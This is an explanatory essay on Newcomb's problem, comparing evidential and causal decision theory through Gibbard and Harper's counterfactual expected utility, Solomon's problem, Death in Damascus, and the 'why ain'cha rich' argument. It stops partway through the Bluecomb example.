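# Newcomb Problems and the Fairness of Rewarding Predicted Behaviour

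## What does it mean to be rewarded for a predicted choice?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person with given beliefs and desires should choose. Someone good at predicting people either puts a large sum in a box or leaves it empty, depending on what he expects a person to do when offered the box. William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Philosophers have used it to test rival accounts of rational choice. It also raises a question about fairness, because one of the person's two options tends to make people rich, and many philosophers think that option is the wrong one.

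### The problem and its payoffs

An agent faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other, which is opaque, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever money she finds. Before she chooses, a predictor forecasts her choice. He puts the million in the opaque box if he expects her to one-box and leaves it empty if he expects her to two-box. Nothing she does afterwards can change the contents, and she knows all of this when she chooses.

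| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, 1974), by the columnist Martin Gardner, includes Nozick's own restatement of the puzzle. The predictor is a "Being", perhaps a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to check a theory of terrestrial psychology. He has a long record of correct predictions about the agent and others in the same situation. He leaves the opaque box empty if he expects her to let a random event, such as a coin toss, decide for her.

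Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that in Nozick's original version, both boxes were opaque, and he gave no percentage for the predictor's accuracy, saying only that the agent had "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Later writers usually let the agent see the $1,000, which makes the story easier to tell without changing its structure. More generally, a Newcomb problem is any choice whose payoff depends partly on an earlier prediction of that choice, where the choice cannot causally affect the prediction.

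### Why take both boxes, and why take one

One act dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, and the dominance argument for two-boxing is that it dominates one-boxing. If the opaque box contains the million, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. The agent doesn't know what the box contains, but she doesn't need to, since taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 better off either way.

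One of Gardner's readers, a physicist, suggested that the contents of a closed box might be unsettled until someone opens it, like the path of an electron in a two-slit experiment. Nozick replied with a version in which the far side of the opaque box is transparent and an observer stares into it for a week before the choice. The observer already sees whether the box contains a million dollars. Nozick could see no significant difference that this made to the decision.

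The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. Write R for his reliability, the probability that the prediction is correct given the choice the agent actually makes. If she one-boxes, she gets the million with probability R and otherwise nothing. If she two-boxes, she gets $1,000 for certain, and the million on top if the predictor got her wrong, which has probability 1 − R. Her expected payoffs, conditional on each choice, are therefore:

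- one-boxing: R × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

At R = 0.99 one-boxing comes to $990,000 and two-boxing to $11,000. To find the point where the two are level, set the first expression above the second:

1,000,000R > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R)

Adding 1,000,000R to both sides gives 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, so one-boxing has the higher expectation whenever R is greater than 0.5005.

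| Reliability R | Expectation of one-boxing | Expectation of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A predictor who does barely better than a coin toss is enough to make the two arguments conflict, though most versions of the story make the predictor nearly infallible. Nozick thought in 1969 that this was necessary, because he presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor's reliability were only 0.6. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, doubts this and expects that many people would take one box at 0.6. Neither offers data. But an agent who accepts the expected-value argument at 0.99 has no obvious reason to drop it at 0.6, where the expected value of one-boxing is still $199,000 higher.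 The low threshold also brings the problem closer to ordinary life, because a predictor doesn't need superhuman powers to meet it. Neal thinks that statistical differences between groups of people would be enough.

The threshold of 0.5005 depends on the relative size of the prizes, and would be 0.55 if the large prize were only ten times the small one. The calculation also assumes that each further dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last. Someone who urgently needs $1,000 and has little use for more would want a more accurate predictor before giving up the sure $1,000.

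Defining R as overall accuracy would allow a predictor who is wrong about every two-boxer. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take one box, and that a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. He is right 99 percent of the time, but he fills every opaque box, so each two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000. The philosopher Isaac Levi complained in 1975 that "highly accurate" leaves room for cases like this. Neal answers this by requiring the same R for people who take one box and people who take two. He also requires that nothing the agent knows about herself should give her reason to think that she is an exception.

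### Where the two arguments part

Dominance reasoning can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as fixed when studying makes passing more likely.

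Many one-boxers think the two-boxer makes the same mistake. They can draw the table as Schmidtz and Wright do, with one column for a correct prediction and one for a mistaken prediction. If the prediction is correct, one-boxing brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing brings $1,000. If it is mistaken, one-boxing brings nothing and two-boxing brings $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. If the prediction has a 90 percent chance of being correct whichever act the agent picks, one-boxing looks plainly better. Both tables describe the situation correctly, so the choice of columns must be justified by something other than the payoffs.

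An obvious rule would be to use dominance only when the probabilities of the columns are the same whatever the agent does. Nozick considered this rule in 1969 but rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S carried a gene that kills people painfully in their thirties, and T did not. Anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency towards the scholarly life. The son must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic. But he notices that choosing graduate school would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball to make an early death less likely.

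Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree. Who the man's father is was settled decades ago, and a baseball contract won't change it. His choice shifts the probabilities only because it is evidence of who his father is. Nozick concluded that what matters is whether an act *influences* the state of the world. In Newcomb's problem it does not, so he favoured taking both boxes.

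Two theories of rational choice grew out of this disagreement. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that is the best news, measured by probabilities conditional on the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. In the standard problem, someone who follows EDT takes one box when R is above 0.5005, and someone who follows CDT takes both boxes whatever the value of R. In 1978, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published one of the first worked-out versions of CDT. They used V for an act's value as news and U for its power to bring about what the agent wants.

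Of the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers trying to resolve the problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Most of the others held that the story was impossible or contradictory, and five proposed to cheat. Philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 poll by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 39 percent of the 1,071 who answered favoured two boxes and 31 percent favoured one, with another 31 percent under "other" (*Survey Results*).

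### What the predictor pays for

A two-boxer usually leaves with $1,000 and the knowledge that less scrupulous reasoners are leaving with a million. She may well feel that the predictor rigged the game against her. Whether she has a case depends on what exactly he is paying for, and a payoff can depend on at least five different things:

- The act. A farmer pays $100 to anyone who picks a row of apple trees.
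- A prediction of the act. Newcomb's predictor fills the opaque box for anyone he expects to leave the $1,000 behind.
- A prediction of an act in some other problem. A mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone she expects would two-box in Newcomb's problem, whatever that person is deciding today.
- The decision procedure, which is the method by which an agent reaches a choice. A predictor rewards people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, and rewards them for choosing by that rule.
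- An unrelated trait. In Nozick's story the son lives or dies by a gene, and his choice of career makes no difference.

The mind reader and the alphabetical rule come from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which defends a third theory against both EDT and CDT. Such cases are easy to confuse with Newcomb's problem, but an example shows the difference. Suppose two people both predictably leave the $1,000 behind, one because she has worked out the expected values and the other because he dislikes carrying two boxes. Newcomb's predictor pays them both. A predictor who paid for following EDT would pay only the first. The mind reader would pay neither, and neither could change that through the decision they face today.

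Nobody thinks it unfair for a farmer to pay only the people who pick apples, since the others could have picked some if they wanted the money. But payment for a gene or for alphabetical reasoning is no evidence that the recipient chose well. The question throughout the dispute over Newcomb's problem is whether being paid for a predicted act is more like being paid for the act itself or being paid for a decision procedure or trait.

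There is a good case for comparing a reward for a predicted choice to a reward for the act itself. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that an agent who wants the million need only take one box predictably, whatever her reasons, and that the predictor penalises two-boxers whatever their theory of rationality. They informally call a problem fair when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem, and they count Newcomb's problem as fair by this standard. Robert Heppe, one of Gardner's correspondents, had already gone further in 1973, writing that the situation "is isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". If Heppe was right, the predictor is rewarding the act itself and simply pays in advance.

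But the farmer's payment, unlike the predictor's, depends causally on what the recipient does. By the time the agent starts to deliberate, the million is in the box or it isn't, just as the gene is in the son's cells or it isn't. The predictor must also have based his forecast on earlier facts about her, such as the state of her brain or her past decisions. Suppose he inferred her choice from her decision theory, knowing that people who accept CDT take both boxes. He then withholds the million from the same people as a predictor who simply disliked causal decision theorists would, and a two-boxer may reasonably ask how the two predictors differ. This is roughly why causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and why one-boxers' greater winnings don't persuade them.

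Neither comparison is decisive just because it is vivid. Nozick warned that one cannot settle a hard case just by finding an easy one that looks similar, since whatever makes one hard and the other easy might also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who offers a parallel must explain why the hard case is less clear, and that explanation must not itself be a reason to treat the two differently. Nozick accepted this requirement for his story of the gene, and he held that it also applied to Heppe's case of the human who moves first.

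## Why do Gibbard and Harper hold that taking both boxes is rational?

Gibbard and Harper agree with Nozick that a rational agent takes both boxes. Nozick had argued for this largely from examples, such as the story of the gene, and Gibbard and Harper wanted a general rule that would explain them. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1981, a reprint of their 1978 paper) begins with an idea that sounds like common sense, which is that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act she is considering, what would happen if she performed it.

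### What would happen if she took both boxes?

The answer to such a question has the form "if I were to do A, O would happen", which Gibbard and Harper call a counterfactual and write A □→ O. It differs from the indicative conditional "if I do A, O will happen". Suppose someone broke a vase while only Ann and Ben were in the room. If Ann didn't break it, Ben did, but it doesn't follow that if Ann hadn't broken it, Ben would have.

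David Lewis sided with Gibbard and Harper. His paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) traces the disagreement over Newcomb's problem to the difference between indicative and counterfactual conditionals. One-boxers are convinced by the indicative conditionals "If I take one box, I will be a millionaire" and "If I take both, I will not." Two-boxers are convinced by the counterfactual "If I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than I will be after taking both." All these conditionals can be true together, so the two sides can disagree without either side being wrong about the facts.

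Gibbard and Harper exclude backtracking counterfactuals, which reason from a change in the present back to a change in the past that would have led to it. A one-boxer uses this kind of reasoning if she argues, "If I were to take both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the opaque box would be empty." To find out what would happen if the agent did A, Gibbard and Harper keep everything up to the moment of decision as it actually is, change only her decision, and follow the consequences forward under the ordinary laws of nature. They do this because deliberation is about what the agent can bring about, and she can't bring about a different past.

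An agent who is in fact going to one-box, and whose opaque box holds the million, would leave with $1,001,000 if she took both boxes, because the million would still be there. The predictor would then have been wrong about her. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a paper that argues against Gibbard and Harper, notes that they accept this consequence even for an "infallible" predictor, by which they mean one who always in fact predicts correctly. Such a predictor is right about every choice people actually make, but he could still have been wrong if they had chosen differently.

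### Two kinds of expected utility

An expected utility is an average of the values of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are. Gibbard and Harper's two kinds differ only in the probabilities they use. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the formulas, where D(O) is the desirability of outcome O and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes:

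V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × D(O)

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × D(O)

V uses the probability of outcome O conditional on act A, which is how likely O is once one learns that the agent does A. U uses the probability that O would happen if she did A. For most everyday choices, these probabilities are the same. Learning that someone will pick the farmer's apples, for example, makes his payment likely, and picking them would also bring it about. U and V differ when an act is evidence for something it does nothing to produce.

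To apply U to Newcomb's problem, Gibbard and Harper need to say when a state of the world is independent of what the agent does. On their definition, as Dorst reports it, a state S is causally independent of the choice between A and B when S would obtain if she did A exactly if S would obtain if she did B. The presence of the million meets this condition once the past is held fixed. So the probability that the million would be there if she one-boxed equals the probability that it would be there if she two-boxed, and both equal her probability that it is there now. Call that probability q. Then:

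U(one-boxing) = q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000q

U(two-boxing) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000,000q + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the value of q. The predictor's reliability R does not enter this comparison, so Gibbard and Harper recommend taking both boxes even when he is never wrong.

Reliability does still matter for q itself. An agent who knows that the predictor is good, and who expects to take one box, should expect to find the million. Suppose that R is 0.99, and write p for her probability that she will one-box. Then q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p), which gives the following values:

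| Her probability of one-boxing (p) | Probability of the million (q) | U(one-boxing) | U(two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

U compares the two acts within a row. V compares the $990,000 for one-boxing in the bottom row with the $11,000 for two-boxing in the top row, as if choosing an act also let the agent choose her row. A one-boxer thinks this is the right comparison, since people who one-box are in the bottom row. Gibbard and Harper think that her choice can't change which row she is in, so she is only deciding whether to take another $1,000.

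As someone who accepts their argument becomes more confident that she will take both boxes, q falls, and she ends up expecting $11,000. But this gives her no reason to change her mind, because two-boxing is still $1,000 better at the top of the table. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) likewise describes deliberation about Newcomb's problem as settling on both boxes while expecting the opaque box to be empty.

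### Solomon and the signs of revolt

Gibbard and Harper's main argument that a rational agent should maximise U rather than V is an example in which maximising V seems plainly a bad choice.

King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. From studying psychology and political science, he has learned that kings are either charismatic or uncharismatic, depending on their genes and early childhood, and that nothing changes this in adulthood. Charismatic kings tend to act justly and rarely face successful revolts, while uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly and are often overthrown. People rebel because uncharismatic kings have a shifty, undignified bearing, not because they act unjustly. Solomon doesn't know which kind of king he is, and he knows that sending for the woman would be unjust. Leaving morality aside, the question is only what would serve his own ends.

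Suppose, for illustration, that keeping the throne is worth 100 to Solomon and the affair is worth 10. Suppose also that he would put the probability of a revolt at 0.8 on learning that he sends for her, and at 0.2 on learning that he abstains. Then V(send) is 0.2 × 100 + 10 = 30 and V(abstain) is 0.8 × 100 = 80, so abstaining has the higher V. To calculate U, let r be his probability that a revolt is coming, which is the same whichever he does. Then U(send) is 100(1 − r) + 10 and U(abstain) is 100(1 − r). Sending for her has the higher U by 10 for every r, just as two-boxing has the higher U by $1,000 for every q.

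If Solomon abstains in order to keep his throne, he gives up an affair he wants and gets no protection from revolt. Whether his subjects revolt depends on his charisma, which abstaining doesn't change. He gains only a reason to be more hopeful that they won't. This is a serious objection to V, and it applies to Newcomb's problem if the two cases have the same structure. Charisma corresponds to the million, and the affair to the extra $1,000.

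The first of two ways to resist is to defend V by saying that Solomon can notice his temptation before he acts. If uncharismatic kings do wrong because they feel tempted, then the temptation is already evidence that he is uncharismatic, and acting adds no more. V would then agree with U. Philosophers call this the "tickle" defence. A commenter in the forum discussion *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?* thinks that it rescues EDT from several such cases but also makes EDT recommend taking both boxes. If so, it doesn't help anyone who wants V to recommend taking one box.

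The other way is to accept Gibbard and Harper's verdict on Solomon but deny that it applies to Newcomb's problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky does this in *Timeless Decision Theory*, giving the causal answer for Solomon and the one-box answer for Newcomb's problem. He treats the agent as a computational process whose result can be correlated with the results of other processes. A predictor who works out what the agent will decide is plausibly running such a process, whereas Solomon's charisma doesn't compute anything. So Solomon's case counts against V, but it doesn't show that U is the right replacement, since a theory can agree with U about Solomon and still recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

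### The moral about irrationality

Gibbard and Harper knew that people who maximise U would leave Newcomb's problem poorer than people who maximise V. The moral they drew, which Lewis quotes, is that "irrationality will be richly rewarded" whenever a skilled predictor pays well for the irrational choices he foresees, and that rational choosers will then go without. Lewis suggests saying "pre-rewarded" instead, because "rewarded" may imply that the irrational choice causes the payment, which the predictor has already made.

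The moral combines a general claim, that a predictor can make irrational people rich, with a particular one, that Newcomb's predictor does so. The general claim is easy to accept if the predictor keeps his rewards secret. Suppose he secretly leaves a million dollars for anyone he expects to burn a ten-dollar bill tomorrow for no reason. The people who burn their money get rich, but nobody would conclude that they acted sensibly, since they had no idea there was anything to gain.

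It is harder to accept if he announces his policy, as Newcomb's predictor does. Someone who maximises V will say that burning the bill is now rational, because it is good evidence that she has a large bank balance. Lewis concedes that one-boxers can consistently reject the moral for this reason, and calls the result a standoff.

The claim that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality needs a further premise, that leaving the $1,000 behind is irrational, because he pays for predicted one-boxing whatever the reasons behind it. Gibbard and Harper support this premise with the argument for U and the example of Solomon, and the moral adds no further support. It explains to someone who already accepts U how two-boxers could be both rational and poorer, but it doesn't rebut the one-boxer's view that the winnings themselves are evidence about which choice is rational.

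### Death in Damascus

U always recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem because two-boxing is better in every row of the table. Gibbard and Harper also describe a case where U's advice keeps changing. In the passage Armendt quotes, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

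Gibbard and Harper then suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, which he draws up weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, who rewards one particular act, Death punishes whichever act he has predicted, so the man can't do well by being predictable.

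Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and write d for the man's probability that the book says Damascus. Then U(Damascus) is 1 − d and U(Aleppo) is d, and he should go wherever the book probably doesn't send Death. But what he thinks the book says depends on what he expects to do. If Death's predictions are right 90 percent of the time, the numbers come out like this:

| His probability of staying in Damascus | Probability that the book says Damascus (d) | U(Damascus) | U(Aleppo) |
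|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Whichever city he leans towards, the other looks better. Neither act is *ratifiable*, which means that neither still looks best once he has decided on it. This problem does not arise for V. His chance of survival conditional on going to either city is 0.1, so the two have equal V however he leans.

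Armendt is one of several writers who have tried to say what a U-maximiser should do. He follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms in treating deliberation as a process that takes time. The man raises his probability of doing whatever currently looks better, revises his beliefs about the book, and compares the cities again. Under plausible assumptions he ends in the middle row, where neither city looks better and he simply picks one. Armendt sees no defect in U here, since a rational choice should rest on everything the agent believes when she makes it, including what she has learned from her own deliberation.

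The middle row does show that U is a poor guide to how well things will go. U is 0.5 for each city, though the man knows that his chance of surviving is only 0.1 whichever he picks. Tossing a coin would raise his chance to 0.5 if Death couldn't foresee how it would land, and Harper later pointed out that a 50–50 mixture of the two acts is ratifiable, though neither act alone is. But Paul Weirich removed that option in 1985 by rewriting the story so that Death hunts down anyone who randomises.

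U is harder to defend if the ride to Aleppo lowers the man's utility by 0.1. V is then higher for Damascus, since his chance of survival is 0.1 in either city and staying saves him the journey. U is still equal for the two cities when d is 0.55, which is when he thinks he is about 56 percent likely to stay. At that point, maximizing U permits him to accept the loss of utility for a camel ride that he doesn't expect to improve his chance of survival.

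Instability also underlies Andy Egan's well-known counterexample to CDT, which Armendt discusses. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a trained shot and is fairly confident that she won't shoot. But most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. If she begins 80 percent confident that she would hit, U(shoot) is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so shooting has the higher U. Egan thinks shooting is plainly irrational.

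Armendt answers that Mary's willingness to shoot is evidence of the lesion. Once she takes it into account, her confidence that she would hit may drop to 0.2, which makes U(shoot) −6, so that maximising U means refraining. This is a good reply to Egan, but it relies on Mary continuing to deliberate. The rule "maximise U" doesn't specify when she has deliberated enough, and Armendt recognises that endorsing an act at a particular moment requires a further principle. *Cheating Death in Damascus* is harsher, holding that problems like this one are fatal to both CDT and EDT. It uses them to argue for functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent should choose as if fixing the output of her decision function wherever anyone computes or models it.

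### Do the counterfactuals come out as they should?

The whole case for two-boxing depends on the claim that the agent's choice would make no difference to whether the million is there. Critics attacked this claim at once. In 1978 Hunter and Richter disputed the truth-values and probabilities that Gibbard and Harper gave to their counterfactuals, and concluded that the method doesn't adequately represent rational choice. Terence Horgan argued in 1981 that "what would happen" can be interpreted in more than one way, since one can hold the past fixed and let the predictor be wrong, or keep the predictor right and let the past differ. He preferred the second interpretation for Newcomb's problem because the agent is nearly certain that the predictor has correctly predicted her actual choice.

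Ordinary speech gives these critics some support. *Two-boxing is irrational* takes an example from the philosopher Kent Bach. Someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep went to bed at midnight and got up at 8. He can truly say that if he had got up at 6, he would have gone to bed at 10. This sentence backtracks, but it is easy to understand. An undecided agent in Newcomb's problem likewise seems to have excellent grounds for saying "if I were to take one box, I would get a million", while it would be bizarre for her to say "if I were to take both, I would get $1,001,000". Yet for Gibbard and Harper these two sentences are true or false together, and both have probability q.

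Dorst has a more technical version of the objection. He holds that a reliable predictor must be right about the agent in most of the nearby possible situations where she faces this choice. If she thought the predictor was often wrong in those situations, she could hardly be confident that he was right in this one, which for all she knows might be any of them. The counterfactuals in Gibbard and Harper's formula are also about nearby possible situations. In the nearest one where she two-boxes, a predictor this reliable has foreseen it and the box is empty. If he is perfectly reliable in this sense, the probability of the million is 1 if she were to one-box and 0 if she were to two-box. U(one-boxing) is then $1,000,000 and U(two-boxing) is $1,000, so by Gibbard and Harper's own formula, she should take one box.

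Dorst objects to Gibbard and Harper's definition of causal independence, though he doesn't believe that the choice causes the prediction. He gives a separate example against the definition. Suppose that today is someone's only chance ever to visit the zoo. If she goes, then a year ago she was a year away from going to the zoo, and if she stays at home, she wasn't. By Gibbard and Harper's definition, this fact about last year isn't causally independent of what she does today. But no one thinks that going to the zoo affects the previous year. The fact depends on her choice only because of how it is described.

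The zoo example shows that the definition needs tightening, perhaps by excluding facts that are only nominally about the past. The argument about reliability is less damaging than it looks, because Gibbard and Harper can reply that the nearest situation, for their purposes, is the one that shares the actual past, including the prediction. A predictor who is right in most situations that are nearby in some other sense may still be wrong in that one. Dorst admits that his reading of reliability rests mainly on intuition, and the dispute again depends on whether one should hold the past fixed.

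Holding the past fixed creates a problem if the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the past and the laws together settle what everyone does. The agent could then have chosen differently only if the past had been different or a law had been violated. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, observes that standard theories must therefore give up one of two plausible claims about what would have happened if she had chosen differently: that no law would have been violated, and that the universe would have had the same initial conditions. Giving up either claim causes trouble for theories like Gibbard and Harper's. Gallow proposes an account of counterfactuals that keeps both, so the problem may have a solution, but ordinary usage alone does not provide it.

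### Can they simply stipulate the reading they want?

*Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that English conditionals work as Gibbard and Harper say, but allows that they can stipulate what the conditional in U means. U is a technical quantity, so they can define it with counterfactuals that hold the past fixed, whatever people usually mean by "if I were to". This seems right, and it makes the examples about bedtimes irrelevant to calculating U.

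But the stipulation weakens Gibbard and Harper's initial argument, which appealed to the seemingly common-sense principle that a rational agent should ask what would happen if she performed each act. If that question, in its ordinary sense, sometimes allows backtracking, then the principle doesn't favour U over a rival quantity that uses backtracking counterfactuals. The rival recommends one box when the predictor is reliable enough. Gibbard and Harper need a reason, which a definition can't supply, to think that U and not the rival measures what makes an act worth choosing.

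If Solomon allowed himself to backtrack, he could say that if he were to leave the woman alone, he would have been a charismatic king with a secure throne. That is no better a reason to leave her alone than the one based on V, so the example counts against unrestricted backtracking as well as against V. It doesn't rule out a theory like Yudkowsky's, which makes an exception for predictors but not for charisma. A defender of U must argue separately that predictors deserve no exception.

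In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing but reject the usual argument for it, which is that taking both boxes is better whether or not the million is there. They offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle behind that argument. Their own defence uses a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value.

*Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that any such grounds exist. An agent who has decided on both boxes expects to get $1,000 and still believes that people who take one box get a million, so she can't say that she is aiming for the most money. She can say only that she is aiming to get more than she *would* if she took one box. The paper holds that an aim of this kind justifies an act only if it leads to an aim that can be stated without a counterfactual.

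It illustrates this with a businessman who wants to do better than his rival would in his place. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly with some effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes that his rival would make $1 million. So his goal is to make more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal. The two-boxer can't get a comparable goal from her aim. She believes that the opaque box is empty, so she would get nothing if she took only that box. But getting more than nothing can't be her reason for taking both, because she can't deny that she will get more than nothing if she takes only the opaque box.

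A two-boxer can naturally answer that she does have a plain goal, which is to have the $1,000 she can see in front of her, and that one-boxing can't achieve it. The paper allows a similar goal in a case from David Hume, where a farmer expects no help from his neighbour tomorrow and stays at home today to enjoy his leisure. Its argument against two-boxing works only if the agent must describe her goal as a total sum of money and can't count the $1,000 separately. That isn't an unreasonable demand, since money is all she cares about. But she thinks the rest of the total is already beyond her control, so taking the $1,000 is the only way she can still affect the total.

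## Does the wealth of one-boxers show that they choose better?

A two-boxer can explain why she takes the extra $1,000, but she still sees one-boxers leave with a million. Lewis reports that they taunt her by asking, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Philosophers have developed this taunt into the best-known argument for one-boxing, the argument from riches.

### From richer to more rational

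Suppose that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice people make. The argument then runs:

1. People who take one box leave with $990,000 on average.
2. People who take both boxes leave with $11,000 on average.
3. So people who take one box end up far richer on average.
4. The agent knows this before she chooses.
5. So it is irrational for her to take both boxes.

Some statements of the argument put the two-boxer's average at $10,990. That figure leaves out the $1,000 she collects in addition to the $1,000,000 when the predictor wrongly predicts that she will one-box. With the standard payoffs, her average is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. If the argument's conclusion is right, it counts against causal decision theory as well as two-boxing.

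Nobody disputes steps 1 to 3, which follow from the description of the problem. Step 4 excludes flukes. A lottery winner is richer than most people who saved their money, but she had no reason to expect this when she bought the ticket. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, therefore rest the argument on what people can know in advance. Weatherson (2024) sets out their version in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*: one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing, and everyone can see that it does, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse. Ahmed and Price conclude that if everyone knows that a strategy that is irrational according to CDT will do better on average, it is rational to play it.

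Both versions need a principle to get from "richer on average" to "more rational". An obvious candidate is that an option is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. Wells objects in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that this begs the question. The expected return in this argument is V, the quantity that people should maximise according to EDT. Anyone who accepts the principle has therefore already accepted EDT, and a causalist (a supporter of CDT) will reject the principle for the same reason she rejects EDT.

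An average depends on how people are grouped, though a one-boxer might protest that it is just a fact about money, with no theory built into it. The argument from average wealth relies on grouping people by what they chose, regardless of what was in their boxes, and a causalist wants to know why that is the right grouping.

Wells therefore recasts the argument as an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning someone uses when they see a wet street and conclude that it rained last night. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem are richer on average than people who follow CDT. The best explanation, the argument goes, is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice. This version doesn't define rationality as maximising anything, so a causalist can't dismiss it as circular and has to offer a better explanation of why EDT's followers are richer.

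### Was there ever a million to take?

Lewis argues that two-boxers never had a chance to get the million: "When we made our choices, there were no millions to be had." In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019), Ahmed calls this the opportunity defence and also attributes it to James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). As Ahmed states it, two-boxers' lower return has no bearing on whether they choose rationally, because they typically lack money-making opportunities that one-boxers typically have.

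Suppose that 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and that the predictor correctly predicts the choices of 99 percent of each group.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get nothing | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers who faced the same amount, whether the opaque box was full or empty. One-boxers have the higher average only because most of them had a full box. Lewis and Joyce hold that a choice deserves credit for what it adds to the amount already there, and by that measure two-boxing is the better choice in both cases.

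A causalist can still say that wealth is sometimes a sign of good choices. If two people repeatedly face the same gamble on equal terms, and one pays $3,000 each time for a box that the other takes for free, Wells would blame the first person's poverty on bad decisions. He requires that the people had an equal opportunity to succeed.

The defence is harder to believe when the loss is painful. In *Newcomb University*, a short play (Elga 2019), Professor Causey works in a building with unusual electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will stick a finger in. If it predicts that they will, it shocks them if they do and gives them a slightly worse shock from a distance if they don't. If it predicts that they won't, it leaves them alone if they don't and plays a pleasant tune if they do. Touching the outlet is better in either case, so Causey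 touches every one he passes and gets a shock every time, while children, cats and first-year students walk by unharmed.

Causey can give the same opportunity defence. By the time he reaches an outlet, a shock is coming, and he picks the milder one. Few people will find this comforting, but Elga suspects that our intuitions are unreliable here, since it is hard to imagine a man with his finger in a socket without suspecting that the socket is an ordinary one. If Causey took that suspicion seriously enough, then under CDT he should leave the socket alone. A causalist can also fault Causey for continuing to work in such a building, or for not turning himself into someone who leaves outlets alone.

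### Blue eyes and brain scans

Wells supports the opportunity defence with a problem that he calls Bluecomb. The boxes and prizes are the usual ones, but the predictor is replaced by an observer, who looked at the agent yesterday and put the million in the opaque box if he judged that she had blue eyes. Two agents face this problem once a month. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box and nearly always leaves with $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and nearly always leaves with $1,000. Blue becomes far richer, even though she passes up $1,000 every month and Green takes all the money available to her.

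Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to follow an "insane theory", which advises one-boxing in Bluecomb, and that everyone else tends to follow a "sane theory", which advises two-boxing. The insane theory's followers will be richer on average. Nobody would infer that its advice is good, because the followers' eye colour explains why they are richer.

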